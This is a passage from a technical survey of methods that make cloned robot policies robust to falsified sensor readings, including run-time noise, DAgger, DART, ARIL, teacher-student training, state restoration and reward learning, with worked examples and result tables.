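They attribute the difference to the number of valid actions. In Lift, the arm usually has one sensible movement towards the cube, and averaging slightly different versions of it still gives a sensible movement. In Push-T, the robot can often go round the block on either side. If half the noisy copies produce "left" and half produce "right", the average action moves the robot towards the block. Averaging therefore removes the main advantage of methods like Diffusion Policy, which were designed to choose one of several good actions without blending them.

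The 98 percent on Lift is also less reassuring because these attacks did less damage to the undefended policy than a fixed pattern had. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can average over noisy copies when computing the alteration. The later version of the study, by Kalra and colleagues, lists randomised inputs among the defences that future work should investigate.

### Noise at run time without averaging

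Block and colleagues also add noise at run time, but they use one noisy copy and take the action predicted from it. Their method, HINT, starts with ordinary augmentation, adding Gaussian noise to the recorded observations and training a diffusion model to predict the recorded actions. At run time, it adds fresh noise of the same size to each observation before passing it to the model. Common practice omits this last step, so the model is trained on noisy inputs but run on clean ones.

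Their example is again an obstacle that demonstrators pass on either side. Suppose half the recorded robots are 10 centimetres left of centre and go left, while the other half are 10 centimetres right of centre and go right. Training adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to these positions. A noisy reading of 3 centimetres left could have come from either group, but the left group is more likely, so a well-trained model chooses left about 65 percent of the time. It then follows the complete route for the side it chose. As the reading moves from left to right, the probability of each route changes gradually, but the routes themselves stay the same.

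Adding noise a second time, at run time, keeps the overall mix of behaviour right. In effect, HINT disturbs the current observation, picks a clean observation that could have produced the disturbed one, and acts as the expert did there. Over the states in the recordings, the picked observations have the same distribution as the real ones, so the learner uses each route as often as the expert did. Block and colleagues prove that without the run-time noise, imitation can fail in the worst case.

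The noise makes any policy smooth in its action probabilities, however erratic the underlying network is. If the policy uses a single observation, an error of Euclidean length ε changes the probabilities by at most ε/(2σ). For a window of n recent states, including the actions between them, the limit grows by a factor of √(2n − 1). We can insert the single-observation limit into the certificate for stochastic policies, which gives

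lost return ≤ Rmax·ε/[2σ(1 − γ)²]

With γ = 0.99, this is below the largest possible return only if σ is more than 50 times ε. A robot whose readings may be wrong by 1 millimetre would have to add more than 5 centimetres of noise. That much noise may be acceptable when the robot drives round an obstacle, but not when it fits a nut over a rod.

The guarantee that Block and colleagues prove concerns imitation with working sensors. Let H be the number of action chunks in the task and Wₕ the average distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of actions for chunk h, given the noisy observation. Apart from a factor that depends mainly on the number of state variables and the observation window, the probability that the learner is more than a tolerance d away from the expert at any given time is at most

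C · [dH + (1/d²) Σₕ Wₕ]

where C depends on how stable the system is. The bound grows only linearly with H, and the expert may be inconsistent or rely on memory. It's still demanding. If C were 1 and the task had 50 chunks, a tolerance of 0.001 would contribute 0.05 to the bound, and the Wₕ would have to add up to no more than 0.00000005 to contribute the same amount.

Besides the recordings, the proof needs a low-level controller for each demonstrated action that pulls the system back towards the recorded path. The theorem relies on these controllers to avoid the exponential error growth that other offline methods can suffer. Many robot arms already have such a controller, but for other machines somebody has to compute it from a model of the dynamics. In a simulation of a small drone, a policy trained on one demonstration with these controllers and suitable noise outperformed a policy trained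 on ten without either. The policy must also observe the full state of the system, whereas most cloned robot policies take camera images as input.

Block and colleagues tested run-time noise on Push-T, Can and Square with four training runs per setting. Small amounts of noise did little harm compared with no noise, and slightly improved the results on Push-T and on Can with few demonstrations. With larger amounts, HINT did much better than the usual practice of adding noise only during training. The plotted scores come from the three best saved versions of each policy, and picking those versions requires running the task.

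The theory predicts a benefit under attack, but none of these experiments tested it by altering the sensors. The benefit also depends on which sensors the attacker can reach. The low-level controllers read the robot's position at every step, and adding noise to the policy's input doesn't protect those readings. The soda-can attack didn't alter them, but an attacker who could would steer the controllers directly between the policy's decisions.

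## Training with an expert or simulator that can still be queried

A smoother policy reacts less to a false reading, but it doesn't learn how to recover once a false reading has led the robot off course. If the expert is still available, researchers can run the learner with disturbed sensors, usually in a simulator, and ask the expert for the correct action in each state the learner reaches.

Each answer gives a new training pair (ν(s), π*(s)), which matches the altered observation with the expert's action for the true state. These pairs come from states that the disturbance caused, unlike the pairs in augmented recordings. The expert must see the true state to label it. A person watching the attacked camera feed would instead give the action for ν(s), which matches π*(s) only if the expert-robustness assumption holds.

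### DAgger: the learner acts and the expert labels

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, fixed the driving in the racing game. Ross and colleagues first train a policy on ordinary recordings of the expert. The learner then performs the task while the expert labels every state it reaches. They add these labeled states to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. In early rounds the expert can control some of the steps, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never visit.

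The linear bound on the extra cost, uTe, requires a low error rate in the learner's own states, and this is what DAgger aims for. Let e_N be the average error of the best single policy on the data from all N rounds. If N is roughly proportional to uT and each round provides unlimited data, at least one policy π̂ from the sequence satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTe_N + c

where c doesn't grow with T. The proof relies on a property known as no regret: as the rounds continue, the average error of the policies on each new batch of data approaches the error of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain it for strongly convex losses, which the training loss of a neural network generally isn't.

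In the racing game, one lap produced about 1,000 labels, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. At five labels per second, a human had to steer for about 50 minutes. For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that read the game's internal state, while the learner received only features of the screen image. Cloned policies often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger collected labels for this situation and got Mario through about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 distance units in a stage. It used 100,000 labels, which a program can supply much more easily than a person.

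Ordinary DAgger runs the learner with working sensors, so it may never visit the states an attacker would cause. Suppose cloning has given the lane-keeping car a correction of k = 1.8, while the expert's is 0.5. If the car starts within a centimetre of the centre, its offset shrinks by a fifth at each step. It never leaves the strip the recordings cover, so the new labels add almost nothing. An attacker would take the car 18 centimetres from the centre in one step. There the expert steers back by 9 centimetres, but the learner would steer back by 32 even with a correct reading.

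### DART: noise in the expert's actions

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks of DAgger: labelling is tedious for people, an unfinished policy can take a physical robot into dangerous states, and repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. DART instead keeps the expert in control and adds random noise to the expert's commands. The robot carries out the noisy command, while the recording stores the intended one. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, so the recordings include recoveries.

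The noise should push the robot roughly where the learner's own mistakes would. Laskey and colleagues therefore train a provisional policy and measure its errors on demonstrations. The covariance matrix of the noise is

Σ = (1/T) E Σₜ [π(sₜ) − π*(sₜ)][π(sₜ) − π*(sₜ)]ᵀ

which makes the noise largest in the directions where the learner errs most. They can also scale it up if they expect the final policy to make larger errors. Noise of equal size in every direction worked poorly in their simulations and led to unsafe policies.

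On a simulated humanoid, DART matched DAgger's final performance. But during data collection, DART's noisy expert earned only 5 percent less reward than an undisturbed expert, while DAgger's policies earned over 80 percent less. Four people then trained a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more for each method. Plain cloning succeeded in 49 percent of tests. DART succeeded in 79 percent when the noise was scaled to three times the measured error and in 72 percent when it was scaled to six times, perhaps because the stronger noise made the robot too hard to control.

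DART addresses only the drift into unfamiliar true states. It can't teach a policy to ignore a pattern on a camera image, but it can help indirectly. For example, if noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres disturbs the steering of a lane-keeping expert with k = 0.5, the car's offset has a standard deviation of 5.8 centimetres. The steering commands of policies with k = 0.5 and k = 1.8 then typically differ by several centimetres, compared with at most 1.3 before, so cloning can distinguish the safe policy from the dangerous one.

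The noise has to be large enough for this, but DART sets the noise level from the policy's errors under clean sensing. For the k = 1.8 policy, those errors are at most 1.3 centimetres in the recorded states. Noise of that size would spread the offsets over only about 1.5 centimetres, far less than the 18 centimetres that one false reading can cause.

### ARIL: expert labels under attack

*Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning* (ARIL; Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) adds an attacker to DAgger's loop. Each round first trains an adversary to alter observations so that the current policy chooses wrong actions. The learner then carries out the task under this adversary, and at each step the expert labels the true state s with the correct action. ARIL pairs this label with the altered observation ν(s) and trains a new policy on all the data collected so far. The next round needs a new adversary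 because the old one exploited weaknesses that the retrained policy may no longer have.

One round is enough for the lane-keeping car with k = 1.8. In ten steps under the worst attack, the car reaches offsets of up to 78 centimetres, and every reading overstates the offset by 10 centimetres. The expert labels each true offset with a correction of half that offset towards the centre. The best linear fit to the ten pairs of readings and labels is k = 0.43, which reduces the worst lasting offset from 90 centimetres to 10.

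The robustness theorem for ARIL needs three assumptions. The learner's network must be able to represent the expert's policy (realisability). The expert must act the same way on the altered observation as on the true state. The adversary in each round must be close to the strongest one within the budget.

The argument extends DAgger's. Let πᵢ and νᵢ be the policy and adversary in round i, and let ℓᵢ(π) be the average difference between π(νᵢ(s)) and π*(s) in the states that πᵢ visits under νᵢ. No regret means that

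(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) + γ_N

where γ_N approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. A robust expert would make no errors on the altered observations, and by realisability the learner could do equally well, so the minimum on the right is zero. At least one policy πᵢ therefore has an error of at most γ_N under its own adversary, in the states it reaches under attack. The linear bound converts this error into an extra cost of at most uTγ_N. For continuous actions, u is the extra cost per unit of action error.

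This covers only the adversary νᵢ. If νᵢ comes within κ of the highest cost that any permitted adversary could cause, then for every adversary ν within the budget

J(πᵢ∘ν) ≤ J(π*) + uTγ_N + κ

Each assumption can fail in practice. Expert robustness fails at the junction with two look-alike states, where ARIL would keep storing correct turns that the learner can't choose between. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when realisability fails, meaning the learner can't represent the expert's policy, an expert who gives the value of any queried action doesn't improve the statistical guarantee. The last assumption is hard to check because high returns can come from either a weak adversary or a robust policy.

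### One-step and learned adversaries

A one-step attack uses the gradient of the policy's error once and moves each reading by the full budget in the harmful direction:

ν(s) = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ error)

The one-step attack needs no training and very little computation, so it is a common baseline. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, uses it in tests of a four-legged robot. A learned adversary, like the one that made simulated robots walk in the wrong direction, is trained to cause lasting harm, so a policy that withstands the one-step attack may still fail against it.

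Wang and colleagues tested ARIL on several tasks from the DM Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems, and report that it was more robust than other imitation learning methods under both sensory and physical attacks. ARIL trains against a learned adversary, so it would have an advantage in a test with the same kind of adversary. Simulated tasks like these usually describe the state in a short list of numbers, and finding a near-optimal adversary is much harder for a robot that acts on camera images.

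The method also takes more work than DAgger. The expert must label every state in every round, and training each adversary takes many further runs in which the robot performs badly. The expert may also have to help determine whether an alteration led to a wrong action. A program can do this much work in a simulator, but a person with a physical robot could hardly do so.

It also matters what the adversary can change and how much it knows. In *Robust imitation learning from observation*, Tang (2020) likewise trains a learner and an adversary together, but this adversary physically destabilises the system, so the learner sees new states but no false readings. In *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, the adversary receives the policy's observations plus all the simulator's hidden information. This makes it a strong opponent to train against, although a real attacker would usually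 know less.

### Teachers that see the true state

A simulator provides the true state at every step, so a program can act as the expert. Usually, a teacher policy receives this state, while a student policy receives only what the robot's sensors would provide and learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) traces the method to a 2020 strategy known as learning by cheating. Researchers working on four-legged robots soon adopted it, giving the teacher noiseless robot states and terrain data, and the student a history of measurements.

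Like a human expert, the teacher can either record demonstrations for the student to clone or label the states that the student visits. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a path planner with a perfect map records about 10 million steps for a four-legged robot, and the student clones them from its onboard observations. A person labelling five steps per second would need 23 days without a break. In *GuideWalk* (2026), which follows DAgger, a humanoid student moves through the simulator and the teacher labels every state it visits. *VLA-Stem* (2026) uses a teacher that knows the positions of the target objects to train a safety layer for large robot models.

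These systems deal with ordinary gaps in the robot's view, not with an attacker. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to drones with manipulated sensors. They call the manipulations physical attacks because an attacker could cause them with radio signals, sound or light. But these are sensory attacks, since they falsify only the drone's readings and not its actual position.

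The teacher's network receives the sensor readings and details of the attack: which sensor is affected, how it is corrupted, how large the error is and how long it lasts. It compresses these into a summary of 20 numbers. A control policy learns from rewards to fly the drone using only this summary. The student's network then learns to produce the same summary from the last 200 time steps of sensor readings, and to make the control policy take the same actions. After deployment, the unchanged control policy uses the student's summary. *SteadyTray* (2026) trains a tray-carrying humanoid in a similar way, with a 32-step history and no attacker.

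A history helps because a false signal often contradicts other readings, which a single reading might not reveal. If the GPS position starts to drift while the accelerometer registers no matching movement, a student with memory can learn to rely less on the GPS. The table compares ARMOR with a policy that Dash and colleagues trained against an adversary. Each cell gives the percentage of successful flights, then the percentage of crashes.

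| Training and test | Adversarial training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Five sensors attacked separately, average | 83 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| GPS error that builds up slowly | 63.2 / 18.4 | 80.7 / 0 |
| Trained on GPS attacks, gyroscope attacked | 0 / 60 | 60 / 0 |
| Trained on GPS attacks, gyroscope and accelerometer attacked | 0 / 75 | 50 / 10 |
| Trained on gyroscope attacks, GPS attacked | 5 / 70 | 70 / 5 |
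| Trained on gyroscope attacks, GPS and accelerometer attacked | 5 / 80 | 55 / 8 |

Dash and colleagues give ARMOR's average for the five sensors as 88 percent, but the individual rates average 87.4 percent. ARMOR's advantage on these sensors is small with either figure, but it is much larger for slow errors and for sensors that weren't attacked in training. ARMOR also reached a similar reward in about half as many training steps.

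The attacks in these tests followed preset patterns of drift, oscillation or random error and didn't adapt to the student's network, so the results don't show how well ARMOR would work against a learned adversary. A flight counted as successful if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal, which is generous when the false GPS offsets start at 1 metre. All the tests used one drone model in one simulator. Because the policy learned from rewards, the results support the teacher-student method but don't directly support its use with human demonstrations.

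Image classification offers partial evidence on whether the teacher should see clean or altered inputs. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), students did better on a standard set of small photographs when the teacher processed the clean image, even though the teacher had trained on attacked images. The comparison used a perturbation budget of 2/255.

A drawback of a teacher with a clear view is that it is confident even where the student can't know the answer. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, prove for a model of image classification that confident labels on examples the student can't learn robustly make it memorise noise. The student becomes more robust if the teacher is uncertain about those examples. A robot teacher that knows the true state has no such uncertainty, so the imitation gap remains unless the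 student's memory or other sensors can close it.

### Reusing a few human corrections

A short session of human corrections can be enough if a simulator can adapt them to new situations. Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, trained robot-arm policies on correct object positions and then gave them positions that were wrong by up to 4 centimetres in each direction. For ten episodes per task, a person watched the robot and took over when it made a mistake.

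The system then sets up a new scene with a new false position and runs the policy until contact with an object reveals a mistake. It picks one of the human recoveries, shifts it to match the object's true position, and replays it. If the task succeeds, the system adds the recovery to the training data. The table shows the success rate in percent over 50 trials, for the best saved version of each policy.

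| Data added to the clean demonstrations | Nut onto peg | Two-piece assembly | Coffee pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 human corrections | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 full demonstrations, generated from 10 | 64 | 16 | 18 |
| 1,000 corrections, generated from 10 | 98 | 70 | 80 |

The full demonstrations paired false positions with correct actions, much like augmented recordings. But the person could see the real object and moved straight to it, so these demonstrations contained no recoveries. Collecting ten corrections for the assembly task took 3.6 minutes, and collecting a hundred took 29.9 minutes. The hundred human corrections gave a success rate of 46 percent, below the 70 percent from generated ones.

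The method works only if the robot's observations contain some sign of the mistake. In these three tasks, the policy received the object's true position on contact. With only a partial hint, success was 90 percent for the nut and 66 percent for the assembly. In another task, a nut had its handle on one of two sides, and the observations didn't show which. Policies trained on full demonstrations of both versions succeeded 62 percent of the time, little better than guessing. With generated corrections, the rate was 90 percent, because a fully closed gripper showed that the robot had missed, and the policy could then try the other side. A wrong guess does little harm in this task, unlike at the junction.

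Hoque and colleagues assume rigid objects, slow movements and known object positions during data generation. Their sensor errors were random. An attacker who could falsify the contact signal as well would remove the information that the recoveries depend on.

### When a fitted model can replace the expert

If no human expert is available, a model trained on the old clean recordings can serve as the teacher in a simulator. It receives the true state and can label as many of the states the learner reaches under attack as needed. But it contains no information about the expert beyond the recordings. It can teach the learner to give the same action on an altered observation as on a clean one when the true state resembles the recorded ones, but its labels are unreliable in states the expert never visited. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) describes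 a similar problem with value estimates fitted to an expert's runs. A mediocre expert helped the learner more than a near-optimal one, whose runs may not have included the bad states that a beginner reaches.

Suppose the model fitted to the lane-keeping recordings has k = 1.8. If it labels the same attacked run as before under ARIL's procedure, the resulting student has k = 1.54, so it keeps most of the model's overcorrection. The worst lasting offset falls from 90 to 34 centimetres, compared with 10 when the real expert provides the labels.

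A basic check is to start the simulator in the states that the attacked learner reached and let the fitted model act on the true state. If the model can't complete the task from there, its labels are useless. Passing isn't enough, because the model with k = 1.8 also returns to the centre when its sensors work. The student therefore needs a separate test under attack. Replacing the expert with a fitted model is safest when the old recordings include recoveries from deviations as large as those an attacker can cause. For example, a model fitted to lane-keeping data with strong steering noise would have a correction close to the expert's 0.5 and could provide the missing labels.

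## Estimating the true scene before acting

One approach keeps a policy trained on clean data and corrects its input, whereas smoothing, augmentation and expert queries all change the policy. A second model estimates the true state, or the image an undisturbed camera would have taken, and the policy acts on that estimate.

A predictive model uses the robot's earlier readings and commands to calculate which states could come next. Comparing this prediction with the new reading gives a belief, which is either the set of states that fit both or a probability for each of those states. The policy then acts on the whole belief or on a single best guess.

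### How a belief narrows down the truth

Sun and Zheng, whose pessimistic rule makes the car stop at the junction, define the belief as a set. Let Mₜ contain every state the world could be in at step t, and let oₜ₊₁ be the next observation. Then

Mₜ₊₁ = {s′ : p(s′ | s, aₜ) > 0 for some s in Mₜ} ∩ B(oₜ₊₁)

The first set contains every state that could follow the action aₜ, and B(oₜ₊₁) contains every state within ε of the new reading.

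The lane-keeping car with k = 1.8 shows how much estimating the true scene can help. The car starts at the centre, and the attacker reports an offset of 0.1 metres. From this reading, the car can infer that its true offset is between 0 and 0.2. It steers by −0.18, which puts it between −0.18 and 0.02. The attacker exaggerates again and reports −0.28, which allows offsets from −0.38 to −0.18. Only −0.18 lies in both ranges, so two readings are enough to find the true offset under the same attack that drove the car almost to the edge of the lane.

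The car can't detect a constant error of 0.1 metres, because the error shifts every range equally. A car that steers by the middle of its belief then settles 0.1 metres off centre. No attack within the budget can cause a larger lasting offset, because the belief can only shrink and the error in its midpoint can't keep changing sign. Without the belief, the limit was 0.9 metres. This calculation assumes that the car moves exactly as commanded and that its designers know ε. An unpredictable crosswind would widen the belief at every step and let the attacker move the error again, though only slowly.

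### Pessimistic action on a belief

Sun and Zheng apply their worst-case rule to the belief instead of to every state within ε of the reading. Their attacker knows the task and the policy, sees the true state, and can alter every observation, within the budget.

An exact belief takes too much computation when the state has several continuous variables. For these tasks, a recurrent network trained on runs with random actions and random attacks maintains a set of weighted guesses about the true state. For video games, Sun and Zheng train a diffusion model on clean screens. During play, they add a little noise to the received screen, run the model's noise-removal steps, and use several cleaned versions as the belief.

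The table gives average rewards over ten episodes. In the gridworld, an agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb, and the attack is gradient-based. In Pong, scores range from −21 to 21, and a learned adversary may change each pixel by up to 15/255.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Worst-case rule alone | Estimate alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | −53 | −71 | 46 | 176 |
| Pong | −21 | −21 | 18.8 | 19.3 |

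In Pong, cleaning the screen accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Noise on the pixels produces a screen that the game could never show, and the diffusion model converts it to one that the game could show. In the gridworld, a false position is usually still a possible position, so the estimate stays uncertain and the agent also needs to act cautiously. The gridworld result for the estimate alone has a standard deviation of 134, so its exact value means little.

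### Restoring states from recordings

*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) estimates true states for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings that include rewards. Its diffusion model receives the disturbed reading, the last action and its own estimates of the preceding states. It produces 50 denoised versions of the reading in parallel, and the policy acts on their average. An error in one estimate could carry into the next, much as a cloned policy's mistakes compound, so the model trains on sequences where it must rely on its own earlier estimates.

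The table shows scores for one of their policies, which learns from rewards while staying close to the recorded behaviour. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. A score of 100 roughly matches an expert's performance. "Mixed" recordings come from an agent that was still learning.

| Robot and recordings | No noise | Noise | Noise, with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 93 | 3 | 40 |
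| HalfCheetah, mixed | 48 | 30 | 46 |
| Hopper, expert | 105 | 24 | 56 |
| Hopper, mixed | 96 | 26 | 86 |
| Walker2D, expert | 110 | 93 | 109 |
| Walker2D, mixed | 93 | 60 | 93 |

DMBP's results were less consistent under attack. Yang and Xu's attacker draws 20 random alterations within the budget and keeps either the one that changes the action most or the one that leads to the lowest estimated value. For the same policy on Walker2D with mixed recordings, DMBP raised the score under the action-changing attack from 7 to 66. On Hopper with expert recordings, the score stayed at 37 under the action-changing attack and fell from 67 to 59 under the value-lowering attack.

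*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out that a straightforward use of DMBP relies on correct initial states, and that someone has to set the number of noise-removal steps for each kind and size of noise. The paper adds a forecasting model that first removes constant offsets, the errors that left no detectable sign in the lane-keeping example.

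### Using these methods without rewards

DMBP's restorer needs few changes, because its training loss contains only states and actions. One could train it on clean demonstrations and place it in front of a cloned policy. Clean recordings also avoid the problem *ADG* (2025) raises, that DMBP can't handle disturbed training data. A bigger concern is that expert recordings are narrow. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, DMBP recovered much less of the original score with expert recordings than with mixed ones. The policies also differed, so the restorer may not be the only cause. Still, a predictor trained only on expert behaviour has little basis for estimating states far from it.

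Sun and Zheng's method needs a larger change. Demonstrations could supply a predictive model, at least near the recorded states, but the pessimistic rule compares action values, which come from rewards. A possible substitute is to choose the action a that minimises

max over s in Mₜ of ‖a − π(s)‖

where π is the cloned policy. This keeps the action as close as possible to what the expert would have done in any state of the belief. It works if those actions are similar, but at the junction it would steer the car straight on, between the two turns. A sensible choice there requires an inferred reward or a safe action that somebody specifies by hand.

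### When history makes cloning worse

Giving a cloned policy the past observations directly, without a separate estimator, can make the policy worse even when the sensors work. The policy may rely on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A learner that sees the light can predict the recorded braking almost perfectly, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it never starts braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

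Past observations have a similar effect because they reveal the previous action. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one policy received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one didn't. The policy with history predicted held-out expert actions better, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal this problem, because the expert's previous action predicts the next one there too.

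Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use the term "copycat problem" for a policy learning to repeat the previous action. When a car waits at a red light and then drives off, repeating the previous action is correct at every step except the one where the light changes. A policy that does this has a very low training error, but it stays stopped when the light turns green.

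One study looked for copycats by cloning experts on six simulated robots, giving each clone the current and previous observations. A separate network was then trained to predict a policy's next action from its last nine actions alone. On all six robots, the clone was more predictable than the expert. The prediction error on Hopper was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert, and on Humanoid it was 0.018 for the clone and 0.69 for the expert. More predictable clones tended to earn less reward, and some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

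Wen and colleagues' remedy uses only the recordings. One part of the policy turns the observations into features, and another turns the features into an action. An opposing network learns to predict the previous action from the features and the expert's next action. The policy learns to predict the next action while making the opposing network's prediction fail. If the opposing network did not receive the next action, the policy would also have to discard information that the two actions share and that it needs. They report significant improvements across their tasks.

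De Haan and colleagues instead train a policy that works with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by running the policy or by asking the expert about states where different subsets lead to different actions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) masks misleading inputs using deliberately chosen starting states and needs no further expert labels. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human looked.

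An attacker could also exploit a copycat policy. The policy infers its previous action from the difference between two observations, so a false observation could change which action it repeats. A separate estimator avoids much of the problem because it predicts the current state rather than the expert's response, and the previous action does help to cause that state. The policy then receives only the estimate, but the estimate may still reveal the previous action if it includes velocities.

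### Restoring camera images for large models

Vision-language-action models are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Restoration is attractive for these models because retraining them is expensive and can damage them. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) retrained one such model on images with randomly changed colours to protect it from coloured spotlights. The model learned to ignore colour, and its success rate on real tasks that depend on colour fell from 78.8 percent to at most 48.8 percent. Random changes that preserved hue avoided this loss.

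In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) leave the robot model unchanged and put a restoring network in front of it. They recorded one successful run for each task, damaged the images artificially and trained the network to recover the originals. They also trained it against a discriminator so that its output would look like a real camera image. They call this adversarial training, but the only adversary is the discriminator, as in GAIL.

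The table gives success rates in percent, first without the restorer and then with it. The models are π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA. LIBERO-10 and Meta-World are collections of simulated manipulation tasks.

| Image damage | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 / 89 | 43 / 33 | 58 / 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 / 89 | 16 / 11 | 33 / 41 |
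| Random noise | 87 / 79 | 13 / 4 | 28 / 35 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 / 89 | 1 / 15 | 20 / 41 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 / 87 | 0 / 3 | 21 / 32 |
| Water drops | 68 / 87 | 11 / 15 | 40 / 43 |

The recovery from 2 to 87 percent is striking, but the restorer lowers π0.5's success under random noise, even though the paper lists this case among the recoveries. It also lowers SmolVLA's success on undamaged images by 10 or 11 points. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching it on only when something detects damage.

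The test also favours the restorer, which was trained on the same tasks and the same five kinds of damage. A black square removes the centre of the image, so the network has to fill it in using the surroundings and its training data. In an unfamiliar scene, it might fill in an object that isn't there.

### Cross-checks, alarms and fallback actions

The simplest alarm compares each reading with a prediction. Suppose the lane-keeping car's sensor is normally accurate to 1 centimetre. The change between two readings can then differ from the commanded movement by at most 2 centimetres, so an alarm set just above this gives no false alarms. The attack on the k = 1.8 policy reverses the sign of a 10-centimetre error at every step, which produces a 20-centimetre mismatch and triggers the alarm immediately. An attacker who avoids the alarm can change the error by only 2 centimetres per step, which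 reduces the worst lasting offset from 90 centimetres to 18.

A constant error never triggers this alarm, but an independent second sensor would expose it. When two sensors disagree, there is no way to tell from their readings alone which is wrong, but with three, a majority vote works if the attacker controls only one. The sensors must also measure the same thing. In the soda-can experiment, the arm's own position readings stayed correct but contained no information about where the can was. The two cameras could have checked each other if the attack had altered only one. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of combining several sensors among the field's overlooked problems.

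After an alarm, the robot can act on the predicted state for a while, as Lin and colleagues proposed for Atari games in 2017. According to Yang and Xu, the 2017 network detects an attacked screen and predicts the true one. Without new readings the prediction gets steadily worse, so the robot eventually has to slow down, stop or call a person. As at the junction, clean demonstrations may not show any of these actions. An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose, so the fallback has to be tolerable even if the robot uses it often.

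### An attacker who knows the restorer

A restorer R and a policy π together form a new policy, π(R(o)), which an attacker can target like any other. Its Lipschitz constant can be as large as the product of the two constants, so a restorer may make the robot more sensitive to changes in its observations. Good results on random damage don't rule this out, since the soda-can policy tolerated random noise but failed under a computed pattern.

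Few studies have tested such an attacker. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues included no attacker. Yang and Xu ran an adaptive test in which the attacker passed 20 random alterations through the restorer and chose the worst, but 20 random draws are a weak search when the state has 11 or 17 dimensions. Sun and Zheng describe attacks that manipulate the agent's belief as an open problem.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, including Zheng, 2025) then tested the diffusion version of the pessimistic method and DMBP much more severely. The attacker knows the policy and all its defences, sees the true state, and can change each pixel by any amount. The false images look realistic but show a different situation, such as a crossing without the pedestrian who is standing there. The table gives average rewards over ten runs with an attack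 at every step.

| Task | Ordinary agent, no attack | Pessimistic method, attacked | DMBP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 11 | 19 |
| Driving simulator | 40 | 5 | 6 |

The pessimistic method kept a reward of about 29 in Freeway against conventional attacks of up to 15/255 per pixel. It relied on those attacks producing screens the game could never show. A realistic false image already looks clean, so the restorer has nothing to repair. A failure on such images therefore doesn't show that restoration fails against small pixel changes. The right test for that would be a strong search for attacks through the restorer.

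The most damaging version of these attacks shows the agent a consistent but imaginary sequence of events, which drifts away from the real one. Sun and colleagues point out that a single true reading would expose the attack, if the reading arrives before the harm is done. A radar or a second camera outside the attacker's control could supply that reading.

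## Learning a reward from clean demonstrations

Even a good estimate of the scene can leave two possibilities that call for different actions. The best choice then depends on what each action would gain or lose in either case. Recordings of an expert's actions don't directly show these gains and losses, so reward learning is an attempt to infer them. A new policy can then train on the inferred reward with disturbed sensors and learn actions that the expert never needed.

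*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a deep valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. With a clear view, the short bridge may be the better choice, but in heavy fog the wide one is safer. An expert who always had a clear view would take the short bridge every time, and a policy cloned from that expert would take it even in fog. A policy trained to cross quickly without falling could learn to take the wide one in fog.

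### Inferring the reward, then training under attack

The first stage fits a reward r̂(s, a) to the clean recordings. The second looks for the policy that earns the most of this reward under the strongest adversary within the budget:

max over π, min over ν: E Σₜ γᵗ r̂(sₜ, aₜ), with aₜ drawn from π(· | ν(sₜ))

The policy acts on the altered observation, but the reward depends on the true state. Only the policy goes onto the robot afterwards.

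Both stages usually need practice runs. Many first-stage methods compare the expert's behaviour with the learner's own, and the second stage needs many runs with disturbed sensors. A simulator can supply these runs along with the true states. Without a simulator, inferring a reward doesn't avoid the exponential error growth that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for learners with no further access to the environment.

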